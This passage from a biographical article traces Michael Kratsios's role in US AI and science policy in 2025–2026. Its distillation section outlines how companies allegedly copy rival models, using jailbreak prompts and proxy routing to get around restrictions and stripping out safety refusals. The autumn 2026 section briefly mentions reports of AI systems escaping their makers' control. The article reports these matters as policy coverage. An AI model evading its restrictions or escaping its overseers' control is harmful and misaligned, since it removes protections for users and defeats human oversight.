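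The credit for the plan is hard to divide between Kratsios and Sacks. McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, names them as its co-authors, and Trump later gave them another joint assignment, on state AI laws. But OSTP coordinated how the plan was carried out, so Kratsios was the one who explained it to Congress.

Senators questioned Kratsios about the administration's AI plan on September 10, 2025, in a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which state laws were too restrictive. Kratsios said agency heads would, and he could not promise that Michigan's laws against sexual deepfakes were safe. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited an estimate that data centers could raise Americans' electricity bills by as much as 25% over four years. Kratsios answered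 that no administration had been more committed to lowering energy costs, but gave no estimate of his own.

Several Democrats also asked about Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that had produced antisemitic posts. Under the order on "woke AI", agencies may buy only models that are truth-seeking and accurate. Kratsios agreed that Grok's antisemitic output was neither, and that the rule would apply to any model trained to favor a political view at the expense of accuracy. He did not say that agencies would stop using Grok, and the budget office had not yet defined the order's terms.

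### The case against global governance

Kratsios gave his best-known speech on September 24, 2025, at a UN Security Council debate on AI. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said. The UN's machine-generated transcript continues "in global governance of AI", while Axios has "and global governance". The UN wording leaves room for some kind of global governance without central control. Kratsios ruled that out at the AI summit in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

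Kratsios made three main arguments across the two speeches. The first is that broad regulation encourages centralization, and that central control makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. The second, which he made in New Delhi in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is that policy built on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, a source of abundance that he believes the world abandoned out of fear. The third is that governance "must be local", since it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international schemes are either symbolic or deprive countries of their self-determination.

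Kratsios was more dismissive of AI risk at the UN than he had been in Washington. He told the Security Council that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation, like social equity and "climate catastrophism". Two months earlier, he had told CSIS that the government had a "very important responsibility" to check whether models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but complained that the Biden administration had let such risks dominate its policy. The Action Plan includes this testing among its about 90 tasks.

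He accepts a good deal of governance as long as countries keep control of it. In New Delhi he said the public would not trust AI without policies that protect people, and he again called for rules specific to each sector and use. He announced an industry-led initiative to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He also wants better ways to test models. He told CSIS that the usual method was to have a biologist question a model and see whether it said anything dangerous, which is slow and hard to standardize. He thought NIST should work out how to measure models properly, and he raised the possibility of countries sharing an understanding of best practice.

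Kratsios told the Senate that American standards should be "prominent globally", partly because China wanted a global AI body in Shanghai that would issue rules for the world. In New Delhi he said that the United States did not want to impose global standards. These positions are compatible if other countries adopt American standards voluntarily, but a small country that depends on American chips and models may not feel free to refuse them.

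The same problem affects his idea of "AI sovereignty". He told other governments they could buy American systems and own them: "They build it; it's yours." But he had told CSIS that it would be "a huge, huge problem" if foreign governments ran on non-American models, because those models would take in tax and health records. This is a reasonable worry about China, but a government in Africa or Europe could have the same worry about the United States. Kratsios said encryption and local data centers would keep that government's data under its own control.

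Supporters of international rules had a strong answer at the same Security Council meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. The risks he named included loss of human control and malicious use in biological weapons and cyberattacks. These risks can cross borders, so a country with sensible rules for its own hospitals and cars may still be attacked by someone using a model built abroad, over which it has no say. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies would hold over everyone else.

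His request counts against Kratsios's claim that caution hurts developing countries, as do similar requests for international rules from Panama and Pakistan. The UN also had not set up anything like central control. Its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion, its scientific panel assesses evidence, and neither can impose rules on a country. Kratsios has a stronger case when he doubts that governments that disagree so much would agree on binding rules or keep them. But that doubt is about whether such rules would work, and he also rejected them on principle. Axios pointed out a possible drawback, that the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

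### State laws and the January 2026 hearing

Kratsios also objects to a patchwork of AI rules within the United States. He argues that large companies have enough lawyers to comply with different laws in California and Colorado, but startups do not. In 2025 the administration twice asked Congress to block state AI laws, and both times lawmakers from both parties had the language removed. In December Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and allowing them to withhold broadband money from those states. He told Kratsios and Sacks to draft a national standard for Congress to pass.

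On January 14, 2026, Kratsios defended this approach before a House science subcommittee. He said the legislation should leave in place state laws on child safety, computing infrastructure such as data centers, and the states' own use of AI. He gave no date for the proposal and did not say what the national standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

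So Kratsios could tell the committee what would survive, but not what would replace the rest. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said she believed Trump's order was unconstitutional, and that Congress should not stop states from protecting people if it passed no law of its own. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted Congress to define a federal "lane" and leave states free to act outside it. Kratsios had told CSIS in July that the executive branch could do little alone and that the solution required Congress.

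His office later released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The Revolving Door Project objected that the framework's plans to speed up construction would take away communities' means of opposing AI projects.

Lofgren also raised the sexualized images of real people, including children, that Grok had generated on Musk's social network X. Kratsios replied that misuse of a technology "requires accountability" and not "blanket restrictions" on the technology. That fits his view that rules should govern how a technology is used, but it leaves open how much responsibility a company bears when its product makes misuse easy.

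Members of both parties asked about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit inside NIST that tests advanced models. Obernolte planned a bill to establish the center in law, an idea Kratsios had raised at CSIS in July. Kratsios praised the administration for replacing the earlier AI Safety Institute with CAISI, and for telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. He said "political rhetoric" corrupted the institute's scientific work. In the same year's budget, the administration had proposed cutting NIST's funding by 28%, or $325 million. Congress was on course to reject the cut and keep funding roughly level, McKenzie reported.

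### Science policy and research money

Kratsios told the Senate in September 2025 that Trump had brought a "Golden Age vision of renewed scientific rigor", and a 2026 report was similarly titled *Science: A New Golden Age*. Many researchers lost grants that year. Zhang (2025) reported in *Senate Confirms Leaders for NIH and OSTP* that the National Institutes of Health was already ending grants in large numbers when the Senate confirmed Kratsios. Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, said that by September the administration had canceled $8.9 billion in grants from the institutes and over $800 million from the National Science Foundation.

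Kratsios did not run these agencies, but he defended the policy. He told the House that Trump had always treated AI as a critical research priority when trying to "right-size" the budget, and he had told the Senate Commerce Committee that his office was a "fierce advocate" for basic research at universities. But protecting AI does not address the main objection. Baldwin argued that the cuts hurt the researchers and students American AI depends on, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, told Kratsios in January that the country was losing talent and "destroying our research capacity".

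"Gold Standard Science" is the administration's name for its rules on research quality. Trump set them out in an executive order in May 2025, and Kratsios's office issued guidance to the agencies the next month. Under the rules, research that the government does or relies on should be reproducible, open about its errors and uncertainties, and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. Few scientists disagree with those aims, but many objected to the enforcement because the order put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. They feared that an appointee could use ordinary scientific uncertainty to dismiss findings the administration disliked.

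In November 2025 Kratsios helped introduce the Genesis Mission, the administration's main program for using AI in science. The Department of Energy and its national laboratories are to train AI models on their large data collections to speed up discovery. Kratsios had explained part of the appeal to senators in September, when he described automated laboratories. A researcher submits an experiment and machines carry it out. An AI system can then study the results and choose the next variation to run, which makes the cycle much faster than it would be with people at each step. In January, when the program was two months old, he told the House that Genesis would secure American scientific "dominance" for future generations.

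At the end of that hearing, a Republican congressman complained that American universities were training Chinese students who then went home. Kratsios said his office would make sure that new research funding went to American scientists and students. McKenzie asked OSTP whether this meant citizenship requirements for federal grants, and the office did not respond before publication.

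## Distillation, model testing and the White House's turn on frontier AI, from April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Kratsios sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum accusing foreign companies, mostly in China, of copying American AI models. He signed it, and his office issued it as NSTM-4, the fourth of its National Science and Technology Memoranda. It is the best evidence of what he personally did about AI that year. Over the following months the administration also moved toward testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) before their release, but his role in that is much harder to establish.

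### The distillation memorandum

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. Kratsios objected to adversarial distillation, in which a company does it to a rival's model, at scale and without permission. It works roughly like this:

1. The company opens many accounts with the rival's service, often through intermediaries that hide who and where the user is.
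2. It sends the rival's model a huge number of questions, chosen to cover the abilities it wants, such as programming or reasoning. Some are "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around the model's restrictions.
3. It saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, which leaves a large collection of worked examples.
4. It trains its own model to give similar answers.

The company doesn't need to break into the rival's computers or see inside the model. It also avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) puts the number of questions in the millions.

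A copied model may lack the original's safety restrictions. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests partly from examples of refusals, and the copying company can leave those out. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He added that these actors could remove whatever keeps a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is close to the wording of the 2025 order on "woke AI".

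Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarizes Kratsios's view that the copies perform comparably to the originals on selected benchmarks, or standard tests, at a lower cost. He did not claim that they were as good overall. He predicted that distillation would become less useful as American companies got better at detecting it, and said that developers who relied on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models.

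Kratsios made four commitments on behalf of the government:

- It would tell American AI companies what it knew about the tactics and the actors behind these campaigns.
- It would help the companies coordinate with one another against them.
- It would work with industry on best practices for detecting distillation and limiting the damage.
- It would "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

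None of these is an order to a particular agency, so Kratsios needed others to carry them out.

OpenAI and Anthropic had made the same accusation in February, naming DeepSeek among other Chinese companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted that the public debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were the victims, and that the public record did not show how much any one Chinese developer depended on distillation. Kratsios wrote that the government had information pointing to organized campaigns, which gave the accusation more weight, though outsiders could not check the intelligence.

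China rejected the claims, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Its embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said that China valued intellectual property, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called the claims groundless. O'Brien added that copying "can go both ways", since the American company Anysphere had built its latest coding product on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The comparison is weak, because Moonshot had released that model openly for others to build on. But American companies do use Chinese models, and Just Security warned that sanctions on Chinese developers could cause problems for those that do.

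Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that finding unauthorized distillation among all the legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought companies could help by sharing information with each other. But the companies were unsure how much they could tell competitors without breaking antitrust law, and only the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could give them guidance. Chan also doubted that Trump would want to upset President Xi Jinping just before a visit to Beijing planned for May.

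Other parts of the government also took up the issue. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously backed a bill that would require the government to identify the companies responsible and allow sanctions on them. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June a national security memorandum directed senior officials to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying. GovExec (2026) named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joshua Rudd, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), as officials given this task.

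The most detailed accusation came in September from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and software that switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one.

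With this advisory the government at least partly kept Kratsios's promises to share information and to help companies defend themselves. The advisory also makes his remark about fragile foundations look optimistic, because the three agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development and cut training costs. Detection may eventually remove that advantage, as he predicted, but the agencies said the companies were actively adapting to it. China's commerce ministry answered on September 9 that distillation was "a normal technical and commercial issue" which Washington was politicizing, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation in general is normal, and the American agencies had also called it a legitimate technique, but that description does not answer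 the charge that the companies used hidden accounts to get around their suppliers' terms.

### Screening DNA orders

Kratsios's office also has a biosecurity policy for synthetic DNA and RNA, NSTM-6, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Biologists routinely send genetic sequences to suppliers, which make the molecules and ship them. A person trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same, with or without an AI model's advice on the design. Screening an order means comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is.

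Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, with a system that NIST, the government's standards laboratory, has verified. It must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

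Some laboratories print DNA on their own machines, so no supplier sees the order. The policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

NTI called this a workable system with real consequences, unlike the 2024 framework it replaced. Its main gap is that it does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers can skip the screening and undercut competitors that do it. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market, which the major American suppliers also support. The policy came 15 months after the deadline in Trump's executive order and will not be fully in force until October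 2027. It also depends on NIST to write the standards and test the screening systems if it has the money, and the administration had proposed a large cut to NIST's budget.

It is unclear how much Kratsios shaped NSTM-6, but its rules fit his long-standing view that government should regulate particular uses of a technology. They apply when someone buys or prints DNA, and place no new limits on the AI models that might help design it. The rules are also much stricter than the AI guidance he promoted in 2020, because a laboratory that ignores them can lose its funding.

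### The government's model testers

The main federal unit for testing AI models was CAISI, which had replaced the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in 2025. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not limit the unit to testing machines far smarter than people.

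Companies voluntarily gave the unit access to new models, often before release, and its staff tested what the models could do and how someone might misuse them. Until June it also published some of its results, including evaluations of Chinese models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the unit's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his own job.

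Kratsios had praised the unit before Congress in January. He may have had a more direct role from about April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited him and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed Commerce official. Reuters does not mention whether the two men accepted.

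### From the June order to the September accord

Concern about frontier models grew in the spring, after Anthropic held back the full release of its Mythos model and first gave it to a limited group of organizations so they could look for security flaws. Officials worried that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump told the treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process to measure how good models are at cyberattack and defense. They were also to decide which models were capable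 enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA director could choose when to share the results with developers and researchers.

None of those tasks went to Kratsios, partly because cybersecurity is not his office's specialty. The order also moved testing away from the approach he had recommended. In 2023 he had suggested that the Energy Department's laboratories do this work, and in 2025 he wanted NIST to develop better measurements. The laboratories and NIST do scientific research, much of it in public, while the new process was secret and would give an intelligence agency a large role.

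A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names Cairncross as one of those officials and does not mention Kratsios. It adds that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

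Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the NSA should help secure AI, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that CAISI's reports helped independent researchers, and that businesses had learned about the security problems in Chinese AI from its tests of DeepSeek's models. The last argument should have appealed to Kratsios, who had spent years warning Americans about Chinese technology.

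Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, whose department included CAISI. This suggests he thought the two White House officials were in charge of the matter, which fits the later report of joint management. It does not show that Kratsios ordered or supported the halt.

Other evidence suggests that Kratsios was not central to AI policy that month. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* listed the people running it in June: Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. It also described Cairncross's part and his quarrel with Bessent. Kratsios does not appear, although he had helped write the AI Action Plan less than a year earlier. David Sacks, who had worked on the plan with him, had stepped back from daily involvement. Journalists can miss someone who works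 quietly, but Kratsios's omission is notable because he had usually spoken for the administration on AI strategy in Congress and abroad.

By then the administration was intervening far more directly than Kratsios had ever recommended. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios wrote that this in effect created a licensing regime that might later affect other companies. Kratsios had not asked Congress for such a regime in 2023, and as recently as February he had criticized policy based on "speculative risks". The administration could reply that a model that finds security flaws is no longer a speculative risk, but it is not known whether Kratsios agrees.

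The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still secret, and it remained so in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and wrote that the secrecy left it unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters for Kratsios's export program because a foreign government may want to test an American model before relying on it.

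In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety accord and do "tremendous self-policing". The administration did not explain how it would check whether they complied, according to ABC News. Voluntary commitments fit the approach Kratsios has favored since 2020, but there is no public evidence that he negotiated these.

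### Clayton, CAISSI and the risk report

In early October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The appointment put an intelligence official in charge of coordinating much of the policy that Kratsios and Sacks had led in 2025.

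A week later, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the unit's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, which was not named in the story.

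Critics told the Associated Press they worried the White House would politicize judgments about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needed.

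CAISSI was never fully independent, since it already answered to a commerce secretary Trump had appointed. Publishing its results was a better protection, because outside researchers could see what it had found and notice if the government ignored it. Now that the reports have stopped, a move to the White House carries more risk. Some findings should stay secret, such as attack instructions that a model produced in a test. But Kratsios's own "Gold Standard Science" rules call for government research to be open about its errors and uncertainties, and outsiders can't check whether unpublished reports meet that standard.

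The White House also told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had commissioned PCAST, which Kratsios co-chairs, to write a report on AI risks. It gave no details of the force's work. The council's members know the technology well, but most have run large technology companies, so some would be assessing risks from products their own companies make or use. Kratsios had dismissed existential risk at the UN in 2025, so it would be a real change for him if the report treated loss of control as a serious risk.

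His own public work that autumn was mostly about science. On October 4, at a forum in Japan, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and partner countries issued the "Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science", a joint declaration on strengthening their research. According to Donovan's summary of his October interview with Tyler Cowen, he argued that AI was causing a revolution that scientists would have to adapt to if they wanted to stay relevant, and that the amount of public money in science called for more accountability. Donovan still described him as OSTP's director on November 2.

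Later that month Clayton also took on the job of running the national cyber director's office temporarily while Kirsten Davies, the nominee to lead it, waited for Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. This implies that Cairncross had left or was about to. If the plan for CAISSI went ahead with the same two offices, Kratsios would share responsibility for the government's model testers with Clayton, who was also the AI czar and the head of the intelligence community.
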